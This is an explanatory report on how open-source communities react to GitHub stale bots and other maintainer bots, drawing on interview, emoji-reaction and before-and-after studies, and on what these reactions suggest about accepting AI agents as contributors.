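# What studies of stale bots and other maintainer bots reveal about how communities accept AI agents

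## How open-source projects take in contributions and what their bots do

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Volunteers write and maintain much of it, and most of them coordinate on hosting platforms, above all GitHub. Since about 2017, many GitHub projects have also run bots, small programs that follow fixed rules to close inactive work, propose updates to outside packages or check incoming changes. Researchers have interviewed people who work alongside these bots and measured what changed in projects that adopted them. AI agents, systems that use large language models to plan and carry out several steps, now submit changes to the same projects and review other people's. The research on bots is relevant to these agents because the older bots left one of the few long records of how volunteer communities respond to automation.

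### Issues, pull requests and the shortage of reviewers

Outsiders can submit two kinds of item to a project: issues and pull requests. An issue is a public report of a bug, a request or a question. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which someone with write access must accept before it takes effect. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process. The contributor copies the project (a "fork") or opens a separate line of work inside it (a "branch"), makes the change there, and opens the pull request. Automated tests run, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the contributor revises the change. A maintainer then merges it or closes the pull request without merging.

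GitHub marks every pull request as open, merged or closed. Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Wasted Contributions* that "closed" covers both changes that maintainers rejected and changes that contributors left unfinished, so anyone counting abandoned work has to infer it from the discussion. Usually only the project's owners, members of the organisation behind it and invited collaborators can merge changes, while everyone else can only propose them.

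Few people have the right to merge contributions. The 20 large projects studied by Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* had medians of 1,137 contributors and 41 maintainers. For each pull request, one of those maintainers has to read unfamiliar code, judge whether it belongs in the project and, if it is merged, maintain it. Hanselman (2018), in *Always Be Closing...Pull Requests*, looked at a well-known project with about 978 open pull requests, some dating from 2015, and observed that pull requests "create work for the maintainer" whatever their merit.

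DefinitelyTyped received more submissions than its maintainers could review. The project collects files that describe JavaScript libraries so that the compiler for TypeScript, Microsoft's programming language, can catch mistakes in code that uses them. *Definitely Typed The Movie*, Reilly's insider account, describes how the stream of submissions wore the maintainers down. Some burned out and left. One who stayed, Masahiro Wakame, spent two hours every day reviewing at the peak. When Microsoft's TypeScript team stepped in, more than 500 pull requests were open, most of them very old. In June 2016 the project declared "bankruptcy" and, as Khatoonabadi and colleagues relate in their stale bot study, closed every unresolved pull request from before May of that year to start afresh.

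The closure emptied the list of open pull requests but added no reviewing time. The TypeScript team added some from the middle of 2016 by assigning one of its members to DefinitelyTyped each week, and Reilly reports that the number of open pull requests then generally stayed below 100. *Changes to How We Manage DefinitelyTyped* (Therox, 2020) reports that by 2020 about 250 pull requests were arriving every week and the team was merging over 90% of them itself. That May the project installed a bot that let the people responsible for a single package merge changes to it, provided the tests passed and an owner or maintainer had approved the latest version. The bot helped because it let more people accept changes, and the community was soon merging about 20 pull requests a day this way.

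### How the stale bot works

Developers were arguing over whether to close old pull requests automatically before a standard tool for it existed. In *Auto-warn authors followed by auto-close of very stale PRs* (2016), a thread on a mailing list for the D programming language, Leandro Lucarella said that very old pull requests just clutter the list. Walter Bright, the language's creator, saw no benefit in closing a pull request merely because it was old, since the team sometimes went back and fixed old ones or used them as guides to better ones.

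GitHub's stale bot, released in 2017, put Lucarella's side of the argument into software. Maintainers switch it on by adding a settings file, which may be empty. In that case the original defaults, as Probot, the project that published the bot, documents them, work like this:

1. The bot looks for open issues and pull requests with no update in the last 60 days.
2. It gives each one a label, "wontfix" by default, and posts a comment warning that it will close the item if nothing further happens.
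3. After 7 more days without activity, it closes the item.
4. If anything happens in the meantime, the bot removes the label and the count starts again from zero.

Almost anything counts as activity, including a comment from anyone, a changed label or new code. Items labelled "pinned", "security" or "[Status] Maybe Later" are exempt. Maintainers can change all of these settings, and *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, by Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues, examined how 765 projects did so. The original bot is now retired. Its successor, GitHub's *Close Stale Issues and PRs*, keeps the 60-day and 7-day periods but uses the label "Stale" and exempts nothing by default. The new label is an improvement because the old one, "wontfix", ordinarily records a maintainer's decision not to act, and the bot applied it by default to items on which nobody had made a decision.

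The bot's makers anticipated that contributors might find it "inhospitable or offensive". They answered that letting work languish is more disrespectful, because it sets false expectations, and that a single comment keeps an item open.

Suppose a newcomer opens a pull request on 1 March that fixes a crash. The tests pass and it needs only a maintainer's review, but no maintainer gets round to it. On 30 April the bot labels it "wontfix" and posts the warning. If the newcomer is away that week, the bot closes the pull request on 7 May. If the newcomer writes "still waiting for a review" on 3 May, the bot removes the label, then adds it again on 2 July if there is no further activity. The comment keeps the pull request open but doesn't bring a review any nearer, and the newcomer may have to comment again every two months.

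Now suppose a maintainer had replied on 1 March, asking for a small correction, and the newcomer never answered. The bot would still label the pull request on 30 April and close it on 7 May, as before. It checks only the date of the last update, so it acts the same way whether the maintainers failed to respond, as in the first case, or the contributor did, as in this one.

Contributors and maintainers both commonly go silent, and *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) names these silences as the reasons pull requests stay unresolved. Some projects have tried to address the problem through the wording of their warnings. Apache Beam's warning invites authors to "write any comment" if their pull request still requires a review, which leaves the contributor to report the maintainers' delay. Even well-documented pull requests can be closed as stale, as happened to one in *PatchTrack* (2025),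 an analysis of pull requests in which developers had used ChatGPT.

A person applying a similar rule by hand can do better than the stale bot. In October 2016, Stenberg told users of curl, the data-transfer tool he maintains, that he would close issues and pull requests whose outstanding questions or review comments had gone unanswered for months (*old issues/PRs without attention get closed*, 2016). He starts counting only when the contributor owes a reply. A project can approximate this with the stale bot by exempting a label such as "needs review", but keeping the label accurate takes some of the attention the bot was meant to save.

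### Dependency bots, code review bots and other auto-closers

Most programs rely on packages that other people write and regularly update. Dependency bots, such as Greenkeeper, Dependabot and Renovate, check for new versions and open a pull request for each. For example, typedefs' *Pull requests*, the public list for one small project, shows "Bump json5 from 1.0.1 to 1.0.2", which Dependabot opened in January 2023, above a similar update from February 2022 that was still open. Each update takes little effort to read, but it joins the same queue as all other pull requests.

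Code review bots comment on other people's pull requests, typically to report the results of automated checks. Related bots verify that a contributor has signed a licence agreement, report failed tests or assign a reviewer. According to Khatoonabadi and colleagues' summary of an earlier before-and-after study, projects merged more pull requests after adopting code review bots, with fewer comments on each, but the merged ones took longer to get through. Reviewers built on language models now do similar work. Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the arrival of GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025 as a natural experiment. Human pull requests moved through review more efficiently, but submissions rose sharply at first, apparently because reviewing was faster, and this increased maintainers' workload. Human contributions later declined, while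 the increase in pull requests from bots lasted.

Auto-closers are automations that close an item without a human decision on it, and the stale bot is the best known. npm, which runs the main package registry for JavaScript, announced a stricter timetable for its issue tracker: 3 days for support questions, 7 for issues nobody had triaged, 30 for inactive issues and 60 for inactive pull requests. It exempted anything the team had assigned to a member or a planned release. npm defended the policy as honest, since old issues were unlikely to get attention anyway, and asked people to file a new issue if the problem persisted.

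### Who brings the automation in, and what kind it is

Project maintainers chose and installed all the bots described so far, and they can adjust the bots' settings or switch them off. They have no such control over automation that outsiders send in. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes automated security and code-quality scanners that burdened maintainers with reports long before language models could write code. The person who ran a scanner might get credit for reports that the maintainer had to deal with.

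Automation also differs in whether it follows fixed rules or is an AI agent, and this is independent of whether the project or an outsider chose to use it. A project can install an AI reviewer, and an outsider can submit the output of a simple rule-based scanner. The research on stale bots concerns rule-based programs that projects chose for themselves, while the dispute over AI contributions in 2026 is mostly about agents that strangers direct at a project. These cases differ in both respects, so a difference in how people react to them could come from either. Dependency bots are a useful intermediate case because the project usually installs them, but they act like contributors by opening pull requests that somebody must judge.

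AI agents can do far more than stale bots. A stale bot can compare dates, apply a label, post a prewritten comment and close an issue or pull request. An AI agent in late 2026 can read an issue, find the code responsible, write a fix, run the tests, submit the pull request and revise it when a reviewer objects. It can also review someone else's change or search a whole project for security holes. If it read the discussion under the newcomer's pull request, it could work out that a maintainer needs to reply next.

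People use this ability on a large scale. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million, about six times the March number, which implies that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months. These figures cover all of GitHub, so the share in volunteer projects may be different.

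Human review has not sped up to match. GitHub staff write in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that reviewing a pull request "still takes a human about as long as it ever did". *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that shows how much sifting agents' output can require. GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings about six open-source projects and ended with 99 checked reports, which they sent privately. Without the pilot's staff, the projects' maintainers would have had to do that sorting.

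### What it means to accept a bot or an agent

To say that a community accepts AI agents can mean any of three things. The easiest to count is merging, when the project adds an agent's work to its code. Researchers measure this by the merge rate, the share of pull requests that maintainers accept. The rate means little unless the reader knows which pull requests were counted.

A project can also take the looser approach of tolerating a bot or agent. For example, it might leave the stale bot running despite complaints, or let agent-written pull requests arrive without promising to read them. It can also limit what it tolerates. In June 2026 GitHub began letting projects cap the number of pull requests any one outsider can have open at a time, and a pull request opened by an AI agent counts towards the cap of the user behind it, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits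 Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026).

Standing, the most demanding sense of acceptance, gives a participant a claim on other people's attention and some say in what happens. Projects grant it to people by degrees. A maintainer may exempt a trusted contributor from the cap on open pull requests (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026), vouch for a newcomer, or give someone the right to merge.

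Technical permissions are a poor guide to a contributor's standing in a project. The stale bot has the write access it needs to close other people's issues and pull requests, which newcomers can't do, but nobody consults it about the project's direction. A merged patch can also be misleading evidence of an agent's standing, because the maintainer may have been persuaded by the code or may simply trust the person who sent it.

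## What developers say about bots in interviews, essays and reactions

People can resent a bot even when a project has chosen it and kept it running for years. To find out why, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 developers who had worked with bots on pull requests for their paper *Don't Disturb Me*. Eighteen maintained projects that used bots, and the other three had only contributed to such projects. The researchers looked for people who had posted about GitHub bots on Twitter and emailed people at projects that ran three or more bots, so the sample probably leans towards developers who had a lot of experience with bots and opinions about them.

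### How bot activity becomes noise

The researchers sorted the interviewees' complaints into 25 challenges. Some concern finding, configuring or hosting a bot, and 12 concern dealing with one on a pull request. Noise came up most often, in 12 of the 21 interviews. Wessel and colleagues developed a theory of noise in which certain bot behaviours cause information overload, which disrupts both conversation and work. The table gives the number of interviewees supporting each link in the theory.

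| Link in the chain | What interviewees described | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying behaviour | Bots act too often or at the wrong moment | 8 |
| Annoying behaviour | Bots post long comments, sometimes with large graphics | 5 |
| Annoying behaviour | Bots do things that nobody asked for or wanted | 4 |
| Aggravating condition | Many bots work in the same project | 8 |
| Information overload | Notifications and repeated information pile up | 7 |
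| Disrupted conversation | Bots interrupt discussions, and people miss comments from humans | 6 |
| Disrupted work | People stop to check, filter or remove bot messages | 5 |

These counts show how many interviewees raised each point, and the interviewers didn't ask all 21 about every point. Four complained about unwanted tasks, but the other 17 may have disliked them too. The counts also don't show how many people had experienced the whole chain. Ten interviewees later read the theory and agreed with it, which is good evidence that it describes their experience but weak evidence of how common that experience is.

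Timing matters partly because of how GitHub's notifications work. One maintainer said that if a bot greets a contributor within a second or two, the contributor is still looking at the page and gets no notification. If the greeting appears three minutes later, the contributor gets a notification, assumes somebody has a question, returns to the page, and finds a message from a bot.

The stale bot produces noise in bursts. According to the same maintainer, a newly installed bot comments on every inactive pull request, and one that recovers from a breakdown posts all the comments it missed. Probot limited its bot to 30 items an hour to avoid triggering GitHub's abuse defences. This spreads a burst over several hours but does not reduce the number of notifications people get.

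Interviewees disagreed about who is bothered most by long bot comments. Some thought that they irritate experienced maintainers but help newcomers, who need the guidance. Another maintainer worried that newcomers would find even one or two comments noisy because the comments were so large. Wessel et al. (2022) then looked for ways to reduce the overload and favoured a "meta-bot" that would manage what other bots post. *Together or Apart?* (2022) describes a trial of this idea in which 25 newcomers tried FunnelBot, which stands between developers and a project's other bots.

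### Consent, newcomers and trust

Grouping a bot's messages together can't resolve complaints that aren't about how many there are. A bot called Orthographic Pedant searched GitHub for spelling mistakes and opened a pull request to correct each one it found. The corrections were small, but the repository owners had never agreed to receive them. An experienced bot developer interviewed by Wessel and colleagues said that "people want to have agency, they want to have a choice". The same objection should apply to AI agents that strangers send to a project, because even if the agents write better code, the owners still haven't agreed to receive it.

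Four interviewees complained that bots enforce inflexible rules. One maintainer said that contributors mostly objected to the strictness of the project's tests and style rules, which people had written and the bot only applied. Unlike a human reviewer, a rule-based bot can't waive a rule for a good patch. An AI agent could in principle consider the circumstances, so this complaint may apply less to AI agents. Another four interviewees objected to bots that pass for human developers. Researchers have also tested the effects of this practice in experiments.

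Three interviewees said that bots can intimidate newcomers, who may not expect to meet one. But the interviewees were mostly maintainers with years of experience, so they were largely describing other people's feelings. Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues (2023) asked about this more directly in *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*. They interviewed 12 developers from four open-source communities and asked, among other questions, how a person would feel if a bot immediately rejected their pull request. One contributor, imagining this happening to a newcomer's first contribution, answered, "I'm done with this project." This contributor had four years' experience, so the answer shows why a newcomer might leave but isn't evidence that any did.

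Two of the 12 said they would enjoy it less if a bot accepted their pull request. One described the joy of finally getting a change merged after many suggestions from reviewers, and said a merge by a bot could not compare. A faster AI reviewer might therefore save maintainers time but remove something volunteers value.

Ghorbani and colleagues then showed 56 people pairs of pull request discussions that differed in only one respect. In two pairs, a bot supplied a bug fix either unprompted or after a developer asked for it. Respondents preferred the bot that waited to be asked in 62 of 112 choices and the unprompted one in 34, and were neutral in the rest. Frequent GitHub users were about evenly split. In the other two pairs, respondents preferred a friendly bot to a strictly factual one by 67 to 36, although one of Wessel and colleagues' interviewees had said that thanks from a non-human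 feels less sincere. Most of the 56 were students, and only ten named a bot they had dealt with, so their answers are a better guide to first impressions than to what maintainers want after reading many friendly bot comments.

Practitioners in industry had more experience of giving bots real tasks. Erlenhov, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development*, interviewed 21 of them, 16 at large companies, and surveyed 111 people. The practitioners did not agree on what a bot is. Among the 60 survey respondents who had used one, 48% mainly thought of a bot as a program they could chat with, 19% as a program that works without prompting, and 13% as a program that handles its task with unusual intelligence. The remaining 20% fitted none of these descriptions. A stale bot counts as a bot under the second description. AI agents come closest to the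 third, "smart" kind, which in 2020 the researchers found only at large companies that had built their own.

Many interviewees brought up trust before the researchers had thought to ask about it. They readily let bots do simple, well-defined jobs, such as restarting a server, but were warier of bots that changed code. Thorough automated tests made them more willing. A bot also had to raise few false alarms, and one developer preferred a bot that missed some problems to one that reported false ones. Another would let a bot act alone only below a set level of risk. But one interviewee had noticed colleagues trusting a bot too much and no longer questioning its suggestions: "They just assume what the bot says must be correct".

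A company that builds its own bot can meet these conditions by tuning the bot and learning how often it makes mistakes. A volunteer who receives a pull request from a stranger's AI agent can require the tests to pass, but doesn't control the agent and may never see its work again.

### Emoji and the tone of comments

Interviews reach few people, who tend to have opinions about bots. Emoji reactions to comments on GitHub, where users can choose from eight emoji, provide a much larger record. Farah, Spaenlehauer and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Reactions to Bot Comments on GitHub*, collected 54 million comments posted on issues by people and bots in 2020. Thumbs-down made up 14.5% of the reactions to bots and 2.19% of the reactions to people. For the stale bot the share was 65.0%, compared with an average of 14.7% across the ten bots that the most users had reacted to. Farah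 and colleagues attribute the stale bot's result to its job of closing issues. Bots with more welcome jobs, such as greeting newcomers or crediting contributors, got a large share of hearts.

These percentages leave out comments that got no reactions. People reacted to 8.92% of human comments but 0.182% of bot comments. The study's totals work out to about 0.4 thumbs-down per 1,000 bot comments, compared with about 3 per 1,000 human comments. Most people probably skip bot comments. The stale bot's 65% is also a share of reactions, so it shows that the people who reacted were mostly displeased, but it doesn't measure the views of the many who saw a warning and didn't react.

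A bot's design can also affect the figures. One bot that labels issues asks people to rate its labels with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 87.5% of the reactions to it were thumbs-up. The researchers read 100 bot comments that had drawn a laughing face and found that some people were laughing at a bot's mistake rather than expressing pleasure, for instance when it closed an issue that somebody had just reported was still present.

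The comments people write after a bot has commented suggest a somewhat more favourable reaction, though the evidence is mixed. Vaccargiu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development*, identified 105 bots in ten projects connected with the Ethereum blockchain and used a language model to score comments for 27 emotions. In 1,511 discussions, they compared what people wrote before the first bot comment and after the last one. The average gratitude score rose by 42.1%, while confusion fell by 19.2% and approval by 13.9%. The changes were small in absolute terms, with gratitude rising from about 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

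The study doesn't show that the bots caused the extra gratitude. Discussions often start with a problem and end with thanks to whoever solved it, and the researchers had no comparison group of discussions without bots. They acknowledge that the tone might have changed anyway. They used a significance test to check whether the difference between earlier and later comments exceeded zero, but their measure of difference can never be negative, so almost any two sets of comments would pass.

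The study also pools all kinds of bots. On issues, a bot's first comment came after a median of about 60 days, which is also the stale bot's default waiting period. On pull requests it came after about 34 minutes, which suggests automated checks. A test report that clears up confusion and a closure that angers someone count equally in the results, so the improvement in tone can't be weighed against the thumbs-down reactions that stale bots receive.

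### The public quarrel over stale bots

Maintainers who defend stale bots usually start with their lack of time. In *Enabling a stale issue bot on my GitHub repositories* (2020), Geerling explained that he maintained 194 repositories on nights and weekends. He used to go through every open issue once a month, then once a quarter. Eventually he did so only for his better-known projects, once or twice a year, and by then more than 1,500 issues were open. Some maintainers also wanted to avoid an unpleasant task. The programming project ReactiveUI announced its new bot in *automatic closure of stale github issues* (2017), where its maintainers admitted that closing old issues and half-finished pull requests by hand "always feels awkward".

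DeVault (2021), in *GitHub stale bot considered harmful*, thought such maintainers misunderstood their responsibilities. He argued that they have no obligation to answer every issue, so they can leave a long list open without shame. He saw an issue as a place where users gather details and workarounds, perhaps for years, until one of them writes a fix. He disclosed that he worked for a GitHub competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his motives but doesn't affect his argument.

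How much time a stale bot saves depends on how much time the maintainer spends on open issues. Closing an issue that nobody was going to review saves no reviewing time. It helps someone like Geerling, who kept trying to reread the whole list, but does little for someone who can ignore the list, as DeVault advises. Probot defends its bot by arguing that the list is hard to ignore, because just deciding what to work on can use up all the available time. DeVault also encourages users of SourceHut, his employer's platform, to discuss problems on a mailing list first, and asks them to file a ticket only after confirming the bug or request. His tracker can do without a stale bot partly because unconfirmed reports don't reach it, an advantage that many GitHub projects lack.

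DeVault is right that old issues hold useful information, though closing one doesn't erase it. One project defends its bot in *Stale bot FAQ* by pointing out that the bot doesn't lock issues, so people can still add to the discussion. But closed issues are harder to find, because GitHub's list shows only open ones by default. Someone with the same problem may miss the earlier workaround and file a duplicate report. npm in effect asked for duplicates when it told people in its policy to open a new issue if a problem persisted. Neither side has counted the duplicates, so it isn't clear whether closing old issues saves more sorting than it creates.

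In *Stale bot*, a thread on the forum of the music program beets, a user pointed out that posting on an issue every 60 days to keep it open would just add spam. Under the bot's default settings, an unsolved bug that stays open for two years collects about a dozen warnings and a dozen replies, and everyone following it gets a notification for each. The bot is meant to reduce clutter, but these notifications are the kind of noise that Wessel and colleagues' interviewees complained about. A label that exempts the issue from the bot prevents this.

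Defenders also say that closing an issue or pull request is more honest than leaving it open. Geerling replied to his readers that an old pull request left open leads people to believe it might be merged some day, when it won't be. One reader thought the opposite, because potential users who see many unanswered issues can tell that a project is barely maintained, and a bot hides this by making the project look tidy and active. Geerling is talking about the prospects of one contribution, while the reader is talking about the state of the whole project. A maintainer could be honest about both by closing what will never be merged and stating at the top of the project that it gets little attention.

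However, an automatic closure is an unclear "no", because the usual warning gives no reason except a lack of activity. In his post, Geerling told contributors that he closed things because he lacked the time to review them. In the discussion underneath, he added that he wouldn't want to merge some pull requests even if they worked, because they would make a project harder to maintain or serve too few users. He wondered whether the bot was a way to "force out a 'no'" that he couldn't write himself. Contributors whose pull requests the bot has closed can't tell which reason applies. If the maintainer lacks time, they may want to try again later or offer to help with reviews. If the maintainer doesn't want the change, they would do better to keep a separate copy of the project, as Geerling suggested.

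Some defenders of stale bots take a contributor's silence as a sign that the issue no longer matters. In *This action closes issues where a maintainer or contributor has not responded*, a discussion on the stale bot's own tracker, StingyJack objected to closures when nobody from the project had responded. Another user replied that some problems resolve themselves before a maintainer looks at them, and that a warning is an easy way to find out. That is reasonable for a bug report, whose author may well have found a solution elsewhere, but silence is a poor guide to whether a finished pull request still matters. One of Geerling's readers, Andre Baumeier, pointed to eight open pull requests on a single project, all marked stale, and doubted that any of their authors had lost interest. Baumeier had accepted that Geerling might never review them, but called closing them "a straight punch in the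 face" for people trying to contribute.

The short deadlines that some projects set add to the resentment. In *StaleBots are fine, NudgeBots are better*, Joshi broadly supports the bots but complains about a Microsoft project that gives people four days to answer a question and closes the issue three days later if they don't. The bot starts counting only when the project is waiting for a reply from the person who opened the issue, but someone who goes on holiday for a week can still have their issue closed.

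Several people say that stale bots have put them off contributing. Teh wrote on social media that a stale bot makes writing careful bug reports much less appealing, because a report that took hours may be closed without anyone looking at it. Someone replied that they would never again report a bug to OBS, a video-recording program, after a similar experience. Such statements show how a bot could drive people away, but not how many people feel the same. Someone who swears off a project in anger may come back when they find another bug, and people who didn't mind a closure have little reason to post about it. Khatoonabadi and colleagues did measure a fall in active contributors after projects adopted the bot, but that evidence has its own difficulties.

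A few communities have looked for a compromise. Python's core developers rejected automatic closing but kept a bot that labels inactive work. In *Decision needed*, a thread on Python's forum, one participant saw no benefit in a label that led to no action and wanted the bot removed as well. In *Automatically marking stale PRs as such*, a proposal for the web framework Django divided the work between a person and a bot. The person would read the pull request and its history, write a summary and apply the label, and the bot would close the pull request if 30 days then passed without activity. The contributor would get a reason from someone who had looked at the work. But a volunteer would need the time to read each pull request and the nerve to write the comment, and Geerling and ReactiveUI had turned to a bot because they lacked these.

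## What changed in projects after they adopted a stale bot

GitHub's public records are better evidence of a stale bot's effects than complaints or praise, which cannot show how a project would have fared without the bot. The records include the date of every merge, closure and comment, so researchers can compare a project's activity before and after the bot arrived. They also include every version of the bot's settings file, which shows how maintainers chose to use it.

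### How projects set up the bot

Wessel and colleagues studied the settings files of 765 projects. Of these, 671 used the bot on both issues and pull requests, 75 only on issues, and 19 only on pull requests. After adding the file, 453 projects (59%) never changed it, and most of the others changed it no more than three times. The researchers conclude, probably correctly, that the bot takes little effort to run, but an unchanged file can also mean that nobody checked what the bot was doing. Eight projects set the waiting period to more than 36,000 days, almost a century, apparently because their maintainers misunderstood the bot.

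Only 28% of the 746 projects exempted bug reports from the bot, so in most projects a confirmed bug had no more protection than an inactive question. Wessel and colleagues report that projects generally exempt bug reports, but this mainly describes the 157 projects that wrote separate rules for issues, 106 of which exempted them. Of the 589 projects with one set of rules for issues and pull requests, only 104 did.

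Exemptions for pull requests awaiting review were rarer still. Of the 101 projects with separate rules for pull requests, 59 exempted those awaiting review. There were also 59 that exempted pull requests on hold and 59 that exempted those without a signed licence agreement, which suggests that one organisation had copied the same file across its projects. Of the 589 projects with shared rules, 20 exempted work awaiting review. In most projects, then, the bot could mark a newcomer's finished fix as stale because no maintainer had looked at it.

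Some maintainers were more cautious. In 77 projects they had switched off closing, so the bot only applied labels. The maintainers of SaltStack, a tool for managing servers, began with a very long waiting period and shortened it 59 times between May and December 2017, by 10 to 30 days at a time. The bot therefore reached the oldest issues first, and people could check each batch before the next one arrived, without the usual burst of notifications. By December 2018 the bot had closed more than 3,500 of SaltStack's issues. Moya, a smaller project, also shortened its waiting periods gradually, and one of its contributors expected to eventually reduce the wait to a week.

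### How to measure the effect of a bot

Khatoonabadi and colleagues compared large projects before and after they adopted the bot. They chose the 20 projects with the most pull requests among those that had used the bot on pull requests for at least 12 consecutive months. These included the package collection Homebrew and the home-automation system Home Assistant. For each project, they collected 13 monthly measures, such as the number of merged pull requests and the number of active contributors, for the 12 months before adoption and the 12 months after.

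Simply comparing the two years would be misleading, because the projects were already growing. A project that merged more pull requests in the second year might have merged even more without the bot. Interrupted time series analysis deals with this by estimating the trend before the bot arrived, extending it into the following year, and measuring how far the later figures depart from it. The researchers fitted this equation for each measure:

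Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × timeₜ + β₂ × adoptionₜ + β₃ × months since adoptionₜ + β₄ × controls

- Yₜ is the value of the measure in month t, for example the number of pull requests merged that month.
- β₀ is the starting level.
- Time counts the months from 1 to 24, so β₁ is the trend before the bot arrived.
- Adoption is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, so β₂ is any sudden jump or drop when the bot arrived.
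- Months since adoption is 0 in the first year and then runs from 1 to 12, so β₃ is the change in the trend. The new trend is β₁ + β₃.
- The controls are the project's age and its numbers of pull requests, contributors and maintainers at the time of adoption.

The model also gives each project its own starting level, because some of the 20 are much busier than others. The researchers used logarithms of the measures, so a β₁ of 0.026, for example, means growth of about 2.6% a month. To estimate the effect of adoption, they compared the value from the full equation with the value the old trend predicts, which they calculated by setting both adoption terms to zero.

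### Slower growth in the year after adoption

The monthly trends below come from converting the coefficients that Khatoonabadi and colleagues published into percentages. The last column gives their own estimates.

| Measure | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after | Compared with the predicted trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | +4.2% | +2.0% | 24% fewer over the year |
| Pull requests closed without merging | +3.9% | −0.6% | 15% more in the first month, 10% fewer over the year |
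| Active contributors | +2.6% | +0.4% | 14% fewer per month over the year |
| Wait for a first review (merged pull requests) | +2.9% | −1.6% | 21% shorter over the year |
| Time to resolution (pull requests closed without merging) | +2.9% | −1.4% | 22% shorter in the twelfth month |

The bot first cleared a backlog of old pull requests, as maintainers intend. Judging by the coefficients, closures stayed above the predicted level for about four months, then fell below it. Merges dropped immediately by about 12% and then grew half as fast as before. Merged pull requests also contained 11% fewer commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. The number of comments didn't change, although the researchers had expected the bot's warnings to prompt discussion.

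The number of active contributors in the 20 projects kept rising after they adopted the bot, but much more slowly, so it fell below the prediction. For example, a project with 100 active contributors that grows by 2% a month will have 127 after a year. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, it will have 106, which is 16% below the prediction even though it has gained six people. In the 20 projects, the gap averaged 14% over the year and widened to about 23% by the twelfth month, based on the coefficients.

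The figure also doesn't show that contributors quit. The researchers built their monthly measures from pull requests merged or closed that month. If they counted contributors the same way, they missed people whose pull requests were still open, and slower merging alone would reduce the count. The 13 measures don't include the number of new pull requests. Projects may have merged fewer because fewer arrived, because maintainers accepted a smaller share, or because more stayed open.

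The faster first reviews of merged pull requests also have more than one possible explanation. Khatoonabadi and colleagues suggest that maintainers concentrated on the pull requests most likely to succeed and left the rest for the bot to close. This fits their finding that pull requests that ended up closed waited longer and longer for a first review, a trend that adoption didn't significantly change. But the average wait for merged pull requests could also fall without anyone reviewing faster. If the bot closes pull requests that have waited for months, including some that a maintainer would eventually have merged, those long waits no longer count toward the average.

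### Which pull requests the bot reached

The bot labelled, commented on or closed 6,833 (5.4%) of the 126,378 pull requests that the 20 projects merged or closed in the first year after adoption. In all 20 projects, the people who submitted those 6,833 pull requests had typically submitted fewer before than other contributors. In 19 projects they had a smaller share of their earlier work accepted, and in 18 they had been contributing for a shorter time.

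The difference could be large. In Homebrew, the median contributor whose pull request the bot acted on had submitted 4,343 fewer pull requests than the median for the rest. A gap that size means that a few extremely prolific people submitted most of the other pull requests, so the comparison is largely between these regulars and everyone else.

Many contributors whose pull requests the bot reached had evidently done what reviewers asked and then waited for an answer. The bot wasn't mainly clearing away careless submissions. In 14 of the 20 projects, the pull requests it reached had received more commits after submission than others had. In the open-source game Cataclysm: Dark Days Ahead, the medians differed by 4 commits and 62 changed lines. Contributors of the pull requests the bot reached had also waited longer for a first review in 13 projects and for later responses in 19.

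Newcomers are more likely to get a warning from the bot, even though it treats everyone's pull requests the same way, because their pull requests go quiet more often, partly due to slow reviews. A newcomer may get a warning before hearing from a person, while a regular contributor may never get one.

How often the bot acted depended mostly on the waiting period each project set. Solana, a blockchain project, had 27 open pull requests when it adopted the bot and set the waiting period to about 15 days. In an average month, the bot acted on 71% of its open pull requests and closed 31%. Nixpkgs, a collection of software packages, had 2,054 open pull requests, set the waiting period to 180 days and didn't let the bot close anything. The bot acted on 7% of its open pull requests in an average month.

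Across the 20 projects, the bot unsurprisingly tended to act on a larger share of pull requests where the timer was shorter (rank correlation −0.79, where −1 would mean that a shorter timer always went with a larger share). The correlation between that share and the size of the backlog was −0.31 and not statistically significant. The projects with the longest queues did not use the bot most heavily, so differences in how tidy maintainers wanted the list to be may have mattered more than differences in workload.

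### Whether the bot caused the slowdown

The study's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison group. Researchers could have followed similar large projects without a stale bot over the same months. If growth had slowed in those projects too, the bot would be an unlikely cause of the slowdown.

Without a comparison group, the results depend on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Merges would have had to keep growing by 4.2% a month for another year, or about 64% in total, and the number of contributors by about 37%. These were mostly established projects, with a median age of almost seven years when the researchers collected the data, and few projects of that age can keep growing so fast.

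The timing of adoption could make the problem worse. Maintainers have the most reason to install a stale bot during a surge in submissions, which makes the trend before adoption unusually steep. When the surge passes, growth falls below the prediction whether or not there is a bot. Overload can't explain every adoption, though, because several of the 20 projects had short queues. ERPNext, a business-management program, had only 14 open pull requests when it adopted the bot, and the wiki engine Wikia had 23.

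Maintainers may also change other things around the time they adopt a stale bot. Less than a month before it adopted the bot, DevExtreme, a set of web components, began running its automated tests on pull requests as well as on code already in the project. Khatoonabadi and colleagues reply that most of the 20 projects are unlikely to have made another major change in the same month. The adoption dates support this, because they range from 2017 to 2020 and a single change to GitHub couldn't have coincided with all of them. But maintainers who install a bot to control their queue might also become stricter about what they accept, and that could happen in many projects.

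The study's data would allow a better test. If the bot slowed these projects down, those that used it heavily should have slowed the most. The regression doesn't distinguish heavy from light use, so Nixpkgs, where the bot closed nothing, counts as an adopter just as Solana does. If growth slowed equally in heavy and light users, that would be strong evidence against the bot as the cause.

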